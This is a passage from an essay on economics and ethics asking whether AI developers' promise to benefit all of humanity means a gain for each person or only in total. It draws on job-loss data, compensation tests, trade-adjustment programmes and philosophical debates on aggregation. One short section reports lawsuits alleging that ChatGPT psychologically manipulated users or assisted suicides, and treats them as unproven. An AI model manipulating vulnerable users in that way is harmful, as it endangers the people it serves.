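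Another possible cause is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which made companies more reluctant to hire. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring in exposed jobs fell so much more. The August update strengthens this reply, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

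The best evidence that AI is involved is that the decline is concentrated in occupations where workers mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them with their own work. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

The losers are also hard to identify. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, so the losers are often graduates who never got an offer. They may not know that AI was involved. Some may have found equally good work in a less exposed occupation, and payroll totals can't distinguish them from those who are unemployed. Nobody can tell yet whether the losses will last, partly for the same reason and partly because a graduate who missed out in 2023 has had only three years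 to catch up. The manufacturing workers were still behind after nearly two decades.

### Amodei's forecast of fast growth and lost jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much larger effects than these. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his prediction in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which he still expected AI to "disrupt" half of these jobs within one to five years. In the essay, he also repeated an earlier suggestion that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year.

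An economy growing 10% a year doubles in about seven years, and one growing 20% a year doubles in about four. Average income would rise faster than it ever has in a rich country, while a large group of workers lost the jobs they had trained for. If Amodei is right about both the growth and the job losses, then within a few years AI could fulfill the promise on the aggregate reading but break it on the each-person reading.

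This is a rather loose forecast. A job can be "disrupted" without disappearing, although Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, describes the prediction as one about jobs that "will be eliminated". Kahn also points out that Amodei's record is mixed. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This turned out to be largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was 20–40%.

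Amodei's reasons are more useful than his numbers. When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories, and later into offices. Amodei argues that AI will make such moves harder because it can do so many kinds of mental work at once. A junior analyst who lost a job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI may disrupt all three together. He also fears that AI will displace people according to their general intellectual ability, which they can't change by retraining, and that some could end up in a permanent "underclass". He is less sure of this lasting harm than of a painful transition, and writes that speed alone doesn't mean the labour market will never recover.

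By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he had begun to cite the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, if AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal advice may become so cheap that demand for lawyers rises. But Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption" before the economy adjusts.

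Even if he is right about demand, the new work may not go to the people who lost the old work. A law firm could hire more senior lawyers and no longer need the juniors who used to review documents. At the same event, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, defended an overall gain but conceded that losses can be concentrated. He argued that economies are good at creating new jobs and that life gets better, though "not always if that town loses a factory, but in general better".

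Someone who lost her job to AI could still end up better off overall. If the economy had doubled in size, the government could afford to make her richer than before, though it might not do so.

### Deaths alleged in lawsuits against OpenAI

Some of the most serious losses that people attribute to AI aren't economic. Ebrahim reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the safety of its products. Many plaintiffs allege wrongful death, assisted suicide or psychological manipulation, and others allege negligence.

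The lawsuits by themselves don't establish that ChatGPT has killed anyone, because an accusation can be false. To win a wrongful death case, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant's wrongdoing caused the death, which is difficult when the person had other troubles.

If some of the allegations are true, though, they describe the clearest possible case of a concentrated loss, because nothing the technology does later can compensate a person who has died. Yet these deaths would barely affect the total. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots caused a hundred deaths a year and that we counted each as a loss of $10 million, the order of magnitude that American regulators use to assess safety rules. The loss would be $1 billion, or about half of one per cent of Nguyen's estimate of the gain to American users.

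Chatbots may also have prevented some deaths, for instance by persuading people to see a doctor in time. If a developer's product prevented more deaths than it caused, the developer would have kept its promise on the aggregate reading, as far as deaths are concerned, but on the each-person reading it would still have broken its promise to everyone the product killed.

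## Is it enough that the winners could compensate the losers?

If AI makes a country much richer, its government could tax the people who gained and pay the people who lost. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now called the potential compensation test, or the Kaldor–Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could pay the losers in full and still gain, whether or not they actually pay.

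Suppose AI raises nine people's incomes by $10,000 each and lowers a tenth person's by $30,000, and that these sums are exactly what the change is worth to each of them in money. The winners could give the tenth person $30,000 out of their combined gain of $90,000 and still have $60,000 left, so the change passes the test even if they give her nothing.

If the promise required only that the winners could compensate the losers, a developer could say that AGI benefits all of humanity without measuring anyone's welfare or paying anyone who lost.

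### Why economists wanted the test

Britain's Corn Laws taxed imported grain. Their repeal in 1846 made bread cheaper and cost landowners money. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod argued that to say the community had gained more than the landowners lost, one had to treat everyone affected as equal in some sense. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* explains that Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for doing so. If Robbins was right, economists couldn't recommend free trade, or almost anything else, on the authority of economics.

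Kaldor answered that nobody had to compare the satisfactions of landowners and bread buyers. In a passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he wrote that an economist only had to show that the rest of the community could compensate the losers fully and still be better off. He called it "a political question" whether the landowners should actually get the money.

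Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles. He saw no good reason to combine their readings with one set of weights rather than another, and called equal weights "just one possible system of weights like the rest". This directly challenges any attempt to add up humanity's welfare. But Hicks also saw that a ban on harming anyone would rule out practically every reform, because any price change helps one side of the market and hurts the other. The compensation test seemed to avoid both problems.

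### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. In a simple example, Adam values a loaf of bread as much as two bottles of wine, while Eve values a bottle of wine as much as two loaves. A new technology produces two more bottles but two fewer loaves. Adam gets the extra wine, and Eve loses the bread.

| | Adam | Eve |
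|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 loaves | 2 loaves, 2 bottles |
| After | 2 loaves, 2 bottles | 2 bottles |

Eve has lost two loaves, which are worth one bottle to her. Adam could give her one of his new bottles and keep the other, so the change passes the test. Now suppose someone proposes to undo the change. Adam would lose two bottles, which are worth one loaf to him, and Eve would get two loaves back. She could give him one and keep the other, so the reversal passes too. According to the test, each situation is better than the other.

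Neither situation is wasteful, since Adam and Eve can't make a swap that helps them both. The reversal works because each change makes the loser's preferred good more plentiful, so a small transfer is enough to compensate the loser.

Scitovsky proposed a stricter test, in which a change must pass the compensation test and its reversal must fail it. Paul Samuelson thought even this depended too much on how people happened to share the goods in the two situations. He wanted economists to compare every possible way of sharing them. A technology that produced more of everything would meet Samuelson's standard, but AI may not do that. It could make pictures and legal advice abundant while making paid work as an illustrator scarce.

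Analysts usually add up money rather than goods, which creates another problem. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Boadway showed in 1974 that when relative prices change, people's gains and losses in money can add up to a positive number even though the winners couldn't compensate the losers. A technology that makes some services nearly free but doesn't change the price of housing changes relative prices a great deal.

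### Richer in total, worse off in total

Money is also a poor measure of welfare. Suppose the nine winners each earn $200,000, the loser earns $40,000, and every doubling of income adds 10 points to a person's welfare. An extra $10,000 then adds about 0.7 points to each winner's welfare, or 6.3 points altogether. The loser's income falls to $10,000, which lowers her welfare by 20 points. The change passes the test, but total welfare falls by nearly 14 points. If the winners paid her the $30,000 she lost, total welfare would rise by about 4 points.

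The test can also reject changes that raise total welfare. Suppose a government takes $10,000 from a billionaire, spends $1,000 on administration and gives the remaining $9,000 to a destitute family. The family couldn't repay the billionaire in full, so the transfer fails the test, although it almost certainly does more good than harm. The test is closer to a measure of total wealth, so a developer can't rely on it to show that total welfare has risen.

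In *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, the economist David Friedman concludes that the test does not avoid comparing people's welfare. He points out that some people lose when nobody makes the transfers. Anyone who still calls the change good must be weighing those losses against other people's gains, and the test "just makes the fact less obvious".

### Sen's dilemma

Amartya Sen put the best-known objection as a dilemma. If the winners pay, nobody is worse off, so we don't need to ask what they could have paid to see that the change is an improvement. If they don't pay, the loser has no reason to accept that it is one. Telling the tenth person that the others could easily have covered her $30,000 loss is more likely to anger her than to persuade her that AI has benefited her.

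Despite the dilemma, the test has a modest use. A government can work out in advance whether the gains would cover the losses and, if they would, treat that as a reason to compensate the losers. Similarly, Hicks wanted economists to consider each reform together with a measure of compensation, and to count any harm the necessary taxes might do to production. In the example, the gains leave room for such harm, since the winners could fund the $30,000 even if two-thirds of what they gave up never reached her.

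Hicks admitted that reformers had usually left the losers uncompensated, and that progress had accumulated a "roll of victims". But he didn't think they always deserved payment. One argument against paying them is that they should have allowed for the risk, and Hicks thought this was "probably a decisive consideration" when the change was an invention. That seems harsh on an illustrator who trained in 2010 and could hardly have foreseen image generators. Even if Hicks was right that nobody owes her anything, it doesn't follow that the invention benefited her.

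### What would payment do for the promise?

Actual compensation could turn a gain in the total into a gain for each person. A payment of $30,000 would only bring the tenth person back to where she started, so AI would have harmed nobody but wouldn't have benefited her. If each winner gave up $4,000, she would receive $36,000 and all ten people would be $6,000 better off. The developer could then say that the same technology had benefited everyone.

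Compensation works only for losses that money can make up for. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, Leibenluft (2026) describes a particular harm in having had a job, an income or a standing in the community and then losing it. A translator who loved her work might need much more than her old salary to be as well off without that work, and there may be no sum she would accept.

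No amount of money can compensate someone who has died. Taken literally, the Kaldor–Hicks test would therefore reject any technology that killed even one person, however much everyone else gained. Economists don't normally apply it that way. They value deaths by how much people want in return for accepting small risks, which is reasonable when a regulator is setting safety standards. But what a person will accept for a small risk of death is no guide to what would compensate her for being killed.

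### How well has compensation worked?

The United States tried for sixty years to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, at President Kennedy's urging, as part of a law that lowered tariffs. Kennedy argued that these workers shouldn't bear the full brunt of a policy meant to benefit the country. But he also said that "the accent is on 'adjustment' more than 'assistance'", so TAA was never supposed to compensate workers fully.

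For laid-off workers to qualify, someone had to file a petition for the whole group, and the Labor Department had to find that foreign competition had contributed significantly to the layoffs. Until 2009, only people who produced goods could qualify. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) describes what approved workers could get under the 2002 rules. The main benefits were tuition, weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefit for up to about two years if they trained full-time, and a tax credit for health insurance. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could instead get half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

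Many people who lost their jobs to trade got nothing. In the programme's first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications. They approved 81% in 1980 but fewer than 15% in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. D'Amico and Schochet found that even among eligible workers, only about half received a significant benefit.

Leibenluft compares the roughly 2 million jobs that Chinese competition may have eliminated with the 130,000 workers a year whom TAA covered between 2004 and 2006. This exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is a total and the second is annual. At that rate, TAA would have covered 1.3 million people in a decade. But that number would include workers displaced by imports from other countries, and fewer than 50,000 workers a year started training.

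Congress then let the programme lapse, while imports continued. The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to certify new workers since 1 July 2022. According to a fact sheet, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024), 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting in December 2024 for investigations that the department could no longer carry out.

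D'Amico and Schochet compared TAA participants with similar unemployed workers who weren't eligible. Over four years, participants had less total income, even including their benefits, mainly because they spent so long in training. By the fourth year, they had almost caught up in employment and earnings. The researchers warn that four years may be too short to judge the training, and that many trainees looked for work during a severe recession.

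The economist Benjamin Hyman found a better comparison. Some Labor Department investigators approve many more petitions than others, so similar workers can get different decisions. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, he used this variation and earnings records for 300,000 workers to estimate that approval raised a worker's earnings by $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Leibenluft also reports that Hyman and two colleagues studied the wage supplement by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit of 50. They found that eligibility raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and that the scheme paid for itself.

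These results suggest that TAA was better than its reputation, but a programme can help people without fully compensating them. Someone who had earned $40,000 a year and suffered a lasting 25% loss, like the laid-off Pennsylvania workers, would lose $100,000 over a decade, and Hyman's $50,000 would replace half of that. This comparison is only rough, because the two studies cover different workers.

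The losers would be harder to identify in a similar programme for AI. Some may be graduates who were never hired, and so have no layoff to cite in a petition. Leibenluft suggests that most help should be available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. He thinks it would be perverse to treat someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more generously than a low-wage worker who loses hers for another reason. That is a good argument about fairness, but such a programme would not aim to compensate people for losses caused by AI in particular.

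### What have AI developers offered?

The most ambitious proposal for a binding commitment is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which suggests that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits they make from AI. A company might be more willing to sign while such profits are only a remote possibility, and the paper argues that American corporate law would allow such a promise.

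But the clause would take effect only if a company's profits exceeded a substantial fraction of world output. Even 1% of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, so AI could put millions of people out of work before any company owed anything. The money would also go to the common good, not necessarily to the people who had lost their jobs.

OpenAI has since made many proposals, mostly for governments to carry out. In April 2026 it published a policy blueprint that called for a public wealth fund, dividends for citizens and safety nets that expand automatically. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the blueprint also suggested higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and automation. Altman described the document as a starting point rather than a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

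In its June policy agenda, OpenAI promises to work with policymakers on plans that "contemplate" public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets. It is much firmer about electricity, where it commits to "paying our own way" so that its data centres don't raise other people's bills. That public pledge isn't a contract, but it addresses a specific loss to specific people. The agenda contains no comparable pledge for people who lose their jobs.

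OpenAI may be willing to give up some of its shares. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman has floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to an American public fund. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that no legal mechanism for a public stake existed when President Trump was considering one in June. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American.

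Anthropic's position is similar. Its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) describes the central challenge as "making sure the gains are widely shared". For the worst case, it lists options such as a universal basic income and taxes on AI use, but Gizmodo reports that the company isn't ready to advocate specific policies. Amodei went a little further that month. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports his view that governments may need to tax AI companies to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

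Anthropic has committed $200 million of its own money, but its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains that the money will pay for outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Displaced workers may benefit if the research leads to better policies.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has come close to restating Kaldor's argument. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), he said that if AI spreads quickly and displaces many workers, the tax revenue from the resulting growth could allow policymakers to help them. He may well be right about the revenue, but that leaves Sen's question of whether anyone will pay it out.

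Several of these proposals would also pay everyone the same amount, which is an inefficient way to compensate a few people for large losses. In the money example, suppose the government taxed away the winners' entire $90,000 gain and divided it equally among all ten people. The tenth person would get $9,000 and still be $21,000 worse off. Equal payments could cover her loss only if the gains were much larger. If each winner gained $400,000, a 10% tax on the gains would give everyone $36,000, leaving her $6,000 better off. So a basic income is a more plausible way to keep the promise if AI brings the explosive growth that Amodei considers possible than if it brings an ordinary boom.

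None of these measures obliges a developer to pay the people who lose. Anthropic argues that only governments can comprehensively support workers through the transition. This is largely true, because much of the gain from AI goes to customers and other businesses, which a developer can't tax. But a developer that promises to benefit everyone is then relying on legislators, in the US and abroad, to keep its promise. If an American company's model replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, a US public wealth fund could pay a dividend to every US citizen without paying her anything.

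## Does adding up welfare wrong the people who lose?

People often accept a loss for a larger gain later. A woman who goes to the dentist accepts an unpleasant hour to avoid weeks of toothache, and nobody thinks she has wronged herself. Suppose she could live ten years at a welfare of 50, or nine years at 60 and one at 20. She might sensibly choose the second, because she would get the nine good years as well as the bad one. Plan A divides the same numbers among ten people, so nine of them get 60 and the tenth gets only 20, and the nine may never compensate the tenth.

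### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians take a principle that is reasonable for one person's choices and extend it to a whole society. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", an objection philosophers call the separateness of persons. Robert Nozick made the same point by arguing that someone used for another person's benefit gets no larger good in return for his sacrifice, and "his is the only life he has". For Thomas Nagel, equal concern for everyone means imagining each person's point of view separately instead of merging them into one, as Zhang (2024) explains in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*.

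Rawls's remark is an incomplete account of how utilitarians reach their view, because Harsanyi's aggregation theorem starts from what is good for each individual and doesn't treat society as one large person. The objection is more plausible as a claim about what utilitarians conclude.

Perhaps the claim is that a loss is legitimate only if the person who suffers it is compensated. Plan A fails that test, but so does taxing a billionaire to buy insulin for a stranger. Few critics of utilitarianism would accept such a strict rule. Johan Gustafsson points out in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* (2021) that many of them, including Rawls and Nagel, defend a principle that ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off are. Under that principle too, it makes no difference who is at which level.

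Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, argues that the objection combines two claims. One is that we can't add up different people's welfare to decide which outcome is better, and he considers this untenable. The other is that we can't add it up to decide what we may do. He thinks this second claim depends on distinctions that almost all consequentialists reject, such as the one between killing people and letting them die. That may reassure a consequentialist, but it gives nobody else a reason to reject them. The distinctions matter here because a developer that carries out Plan A makes the tenth person worse off, rather than merely failing to help her.

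Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, considers several interpretations of the objection and argues that none of them justifies rejecting aggregation. One common complaint is that people who add up welfare ignore how it is distributed, but they don't have to. Hirose gives a formula for two people that takes their average welfare and subtracts a quarter of the gap between them:

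½(*w*₁ + *w*₂) − ¼|*w*₁ − *w*₂|.

Suppose we score two people's welfare by taking their average and subtracting a quarter of the gap between them. If both are at 50, the score is 50. If one rises to 90 and the other falls to 20, their average rises to 55, but the score falls to 37.5. So the complaint is fair against a plain sum but not against aggregation in general. It still applies when a developer's promise is read as a claim about total or average welfare, because neither measure subtracts anything for the gap.

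Richard Chappell concedes in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that one kind of utilitarian would deserve the criticism: someone who wanted only a high total. If she could save just one of two poisoning victims, she would be as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks utilitarians should instead want each person's life to go well for that person's sake, in which case they would feel torn between the two victims. Such a utilitarian could approve of Plan A and still regret the tenth person's loss, because the other people's gains outweigh it without cancelling it.

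Chappell's reply shows that utilitarians can value people as individuals. But even if the tenth person accepts that the developer cared about her and was sorry, she can still deny that it benefited her.

Defenders of the objection have tried to make it more precise. Steuwer's *One by One* argues that respecting the separateness of persons requires us to consider each person's point of view separately. If so, we need a way to decide between people whose points of view conflict.

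### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance of surviving. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

Taurek begins with a different case, in which the drug belongs to David. He thinks David may keep it. If we told David that five deaths would be worse than one, he could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and none of the five would lose more than he would. Taurek argues that if David may save himself, someone else who owns the drug and likes David may save him too. But if five deaths were bad enough to create a duty to save the five, the owner's liking for David would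 hardly remove it. Taurek concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have made a promise or have some other special obligation.

The move from David to the other owner is the weakest part of this argument. Taurek accepts that, by the same reasoning, a bystander could save one person's arm instead of another person's life, because the arm's owner would have been free to do so. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, starts from this case and asks whether the arm's owner differs from the rest of us. The obvious difference is that he would have to give up his own arm, whereas we would give up nothing, and a person can be entitled to refuse a sacrifice even if others are not entitled to refuse it for him.

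Taurek's deeper reason for ignoring numbers is that he cares about a loss because of what it means to the person who suffers it, and no one suffers the total. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he writes, because many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. He is right, just as nobody in Plan A enjoys a gain of 90. But it doesn't follow that numbers are irrelevant. When a second person dies, her death matters to her as much as the first person's did to him, and a coin toss gives her death no extra weight. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his view also leads to inconsistent choices.

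Taurek's view doesn't clearly forbid Plan A. He says he isn't arguing that we must always spare the person who faces the greatest pain. He would deny only that a developer could justify the plan by citing a net gain of 60. However, his main cases are about whom to help. He says that if the five took David's own drug by force, they would be murderers. Nobody owns a job as David owns his drug, but a plan that takes away one person's livelihood so that nine others can gain is in some ways more like taking the drug than deciding who should get it.

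### Jones and the football match

T. M. Scanlon developed a more systematic alternative, which he calls contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. A person can object to a principle only by appealing to what it would mean for individuals, herself or others, considered one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism calls this the individualist restriction.

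Scanlon's best-known example is about Jones, who is working in a television station's transmitter room when equipment falls on him. He is in severe pain, and rescuing him now would mean interrupting a football match that a huge number of people are enjoying. The match will end in an hour. Suppose waiting until then would lower Jones's welfare by 100 points, and an interruption would lower each viewer's by a thousandth of a point. To maximize total welfare, we should leave him there if more than 100,000 people are watching. Scanlon instead compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's. No viewer's complaint about missing part of a match is nearly as strong as a complaint about an hour of severe pain, so we should rescue Jones however many people are watching.

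If the strength of a complaint depends only on how much someone stands to lose, this method also rules out Plan A. The tenth person would lose 30 points under the plan, while each of the others would miss out on only 10 if nothing were done. If Plan B is available, her complaint is stronger still, because she would be 34 points worse off under A than under B, while each of the others would be only 6 points better off.

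But comparing complaints doesn't support the each-person reading. If a plan left the tenth person 5 points worse off and still gave everyone else 10, each of them would have a stronger complaint about abandoning it than she would have about going ahead. The developer could then justify the plan to her even though she would lose.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) rejects Gerald Gaus's theory, which comes closer to giving everyone a veto. Gaus held that each person must have sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer a moral principle to having no principle at all. Scanlon objects that a single person who thought the needy didn't deserve help could then block any duty to help them. He prefers to weigh each person's reasons against other people's. So even Scanlon, who thinks we must be able to justify our actions to everyone, doesn't think we must benefit everyone.

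### Why save two people instead of one?

Comparing people one at a time becomes awkward when their complaints are equally strong. Suppose we can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. All three would lose equally by dying, so nobody has the strongest complaint. Yet most people are sure we should save the two.

Scanlon answers that Carol breaks the tie. If we tossed a coin, we would treat Bob and Carol exactly as we would have treated Bob alone, and Carol could object that we had given her life no weight.

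Zhang finds several problems with this answer. Carol's presence would also make a difference if we held a lottery that gave the pair a two-in-three chance. Under Scanlon's argument, Carol has the same complaint whether she is in a group of two or a billion, although her claim to rescue seems stronger in the larger group. Finally, most people would save a large enough number of people from paraplegia rather than save one from death, but one case of paraplegia isn't as bad as a death, so there is no tie to break. If several cases together can match a death, we need to explain why enough headaches can't.

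Scanlon was aware of these difficulties. Zhang quotes him as saying he was "under no illusion" that he "had solved the problem of aggregation". In his 2025 paper, Scanlon writes that his version of contractualism now seems to him to have "some serious problems", though he doesn't regret proposing it.

Zhang looks for a complaint that Bob can make on his own behalf but that still depends on the numbers. If we save Ann, we treat her life as important enough to let two people, Bob and Carol, die for it. Bob's life is just as important, and saving him along with Carol would mean letting only one person die. So we should have a stronger reason to save him than to save Ann. If we save Ann anyway, Bob can object that we have undervalued his life compared with hers. His complaint gets stronger as his group grows, because we would be letting more people die for Ann while still refusing to let one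 die for him.

Zhang argues that when the harms are unequal, what we are willing to give up for each person should be proportional to what that person has at stake. If we let a vast number of people become paraplegic to save one life, each of those who become paraplegic can complain that we have given their own interests far too little weight.

Zhang also has to explain why people with headaches can't make the same complaint. He imagines a stamp collector who wants a rare $900 stamp and could pay for it by hastening his rich uncle's death. Most people would say that the stamp gives him no reason to do this, not even a weak one. Wanting to improve a collection is normally a good reason to act, but the value of the uncle's life "disables" it. Zhang thinks the value of a life disables the reason a headache gives in the same way, and that disabled reasons add up to nothing, however many there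 are.

This account is better than Scanlon's tie-breaker, and it explains why Bob in particular would be wronged. It still relies on totals, though, because Bob's complaint depends on two deaths being worse than one. Zhang accepts this, but he denies that we can infer a duty to bring about a larger total directly from the fact that it is larger.

### Parfit's reply to Scanlon

Derek Parfit thought Scanlon should let the numbers count. In *Responses* (2017), he considers a principle that tells doctors to give one person 20 more years of life instead of giving a thousand other people five more years each. The principle favours the person with the most to gain, but following it means giving up 5,000 years of life to gain 20. Parfit argues that the thousand people could reasonably reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists are likely to reply that without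 the individualist restriction their theory would lose much of what makes it an alternative to utilitarianism.

Parfit also considered what would happen if we faced such choices repeatedly. Suppose we can give one person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute, and we make this choice once for each member of a community of just over a million. A year is about 526,000 minutes, so everyone gains about two years if we always choose the minute, but only one if we always choose the year. Always favouring the person with the most to gain therefore leaves everyone worse off than always choosing the minute.

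This is a strong argument against ignoring small benefits, but it assumes that everyone takes a turn at being the person who could have had the extra year. Losses from economic change are often less evenly spread. Some American manufacturing workers, for example, never recovered their earnings after the China shock, and the people who gained did not take a similar loss in turn.

### Can utilitarians do without the sum?

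Even if adding up people's welfare is objectionable, utilitarians may not need to do it. Gustafsson derives the same verdicts from four principles that never compare one group's total with another's:

1. If two outcomes differ only in that two people have swapped places, they are equally good.
2. If everyone stands to gain or lose the same amount in one choice as in another, and the two outcomes in one choice are equally good, so are the two in the other.
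3. A Pareto improvement makes an outcome better.
4. An outcome that equals or beats another also equals or beats everything that the other one equals or beats.

Gustafsson's examples have three people, but the method also works for the ten-person case. If the tenth person is at 60 and the first is at 50, and they swap places, the tenth loses 10 points, the first gains 10, and the outcome is equally good. By the second principle, moving 10 points from the tenth person to the first is therefore neutral whatever levels they start at. The same is true for any other pair, so we can get from no plan to Plan A in four steps.

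| | Tenth person | First | Second | Third | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 each |
| Step 1 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 each |
| Step 2 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 each |
| Step 3 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 each |
| Plan A | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 each |

Each of the first three steps takes 10 points from the tenth person and gives 10 to someone else, so none of them makes things better or worse. The last step helps six people and harms no one. Plan A is therefore better than no plan. Gustafsson proves that when the population is fixed, finite and larger than one, principles like these always agree with the utilitarian ranking.

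An egalitarian can reject the second principle, as Gustafsson acknowledges. In step 3, someone at 30 loses 10 points so that someone at 50 can gain 10, and many people would say this makes things worse.

A critic who compares complaints only by their size must instead reject the fourth principle, transitivity. She would consider each of the first three steps a tie, at 10 points against 10, and the last step an improvement. Yet she rejects Plan A as a whole because the tenth person loses 30 points and nobody else gains more than 10. To hold both judgements, she must accept that a series of steps can make things worse even though no single step does. That is an uncomfortable position, although she might reply that what we can justify to people depends on which alternatives we are comparing.

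Gustafsson's argument answers the charge that utilitarian verdicts must rest on comparing sums. It doesn't answer someone who objects to the verdict itself.

### Adding up only the claims that are close enough

Many people want the number of people affected to matter in some cases but not in others. They would prevent a thousand cases of paraplegia rather than one death, but they wouldn't let someone die to prevent headaches, no matter how many. Limited aggregation is meant to accommodate both judgements. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined the position, and Alex Voorhoeve developed it in full in 2014.

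On Voorhoeve's version, a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it opposes. We then add up the relevant claims on each side and choose the option that satisfies the larger sum.

Under Voorhoeve's test of relevance, a person's claim counts against a stranger's if she would be permitted to save herself from a harm instead of saving the stranger from a worse one. For example, she may save her own legs instead of a stranger's life, but she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) asks instead whether we could sympathise with her desire to put her own claim first.

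Zhang has a good objection to the permission test. Suppose a woman has solemnly promised to save a friend's life even if she loses both arms doing so. She is no longer permitted to favour her arms over his life, but a bystander who had to choose between the two should surely still count the loss of her arms.

The table applies limited aggregation to three imaginary technologies, on the assumption that a gain of 20 is relevant to a loss of 30 but a gain of half a point or less isn't relevant to any of the losses.

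| Technology | Gains | Losses | By the sum | By limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves people a few seconds | 0.001 each for 1 billion people | 50 for one person, who dies | Go ahead (1,000,000 against 50) | Don't (0 against 50) |
| Creates good jobs | 20 each for 1,000 people | 30 each for 50 people who lose their livelihoods | Go ahead (20,000 against 1,500) | Go ahead (20,000 against 1,500) |
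| Makes shopping slightly cheaper | 0.5 each for 1 million people | 30 each for 50 people who lose their livelihoods | Go ahead (500,000 against 1,500) | Don't (0 against 1,500) |

By the sum, all three technologies should go ahead. On limited aggregation, small conveniences can't justify a death or the loss of fifty livelihoods, but a thousand good jobs can justify the loss of fifty. (The first row assumes that we know someone will die. Nearly every useful product carries some small risk of death, and a complaint about a risk may be much weaker.)

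Plan A is harder to judge. If a gain must be at least half as large as the opposing loss to count, the nine gains of 10 don't count against the tenth person's loss of 30, and the plan fails. If a quarter is enough, the gains add up to 90, which outweighs the loss, and the plan goes ahead. It probably also goes ahead under Voorhoeve's permission test, since most people would think someone may keep a gain of 10 points even if giving it up would spare a stranger a loss of 30.

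The same question arises about the benefits people report from AI. The median American user's gain of about $138 a year is surely too small to count against a lost livelihood. Users who value the tools at $500 a month or more have a better case, but it is far from obvious where to draw the line.

This would make limited aggregation difficult for a developer to apply, but the view captures a distinction that total welfare leaves out. Many people would accept that a technology which ruins some workers can be justified if it gives many others a decent living, but would be appalled if all it did was save everyone else a few seconds a day.

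### Does limited aggregation lead to inconsistent choices?

In 2018, Joe Horton argued that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024), James Hart explains the dilemma using death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. He supposes that each harm is twice as bad as the next, so four lost limbs are as bad as one death, and four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia. Lost fingers can count against paraplegia, but no number of them can count against a death.

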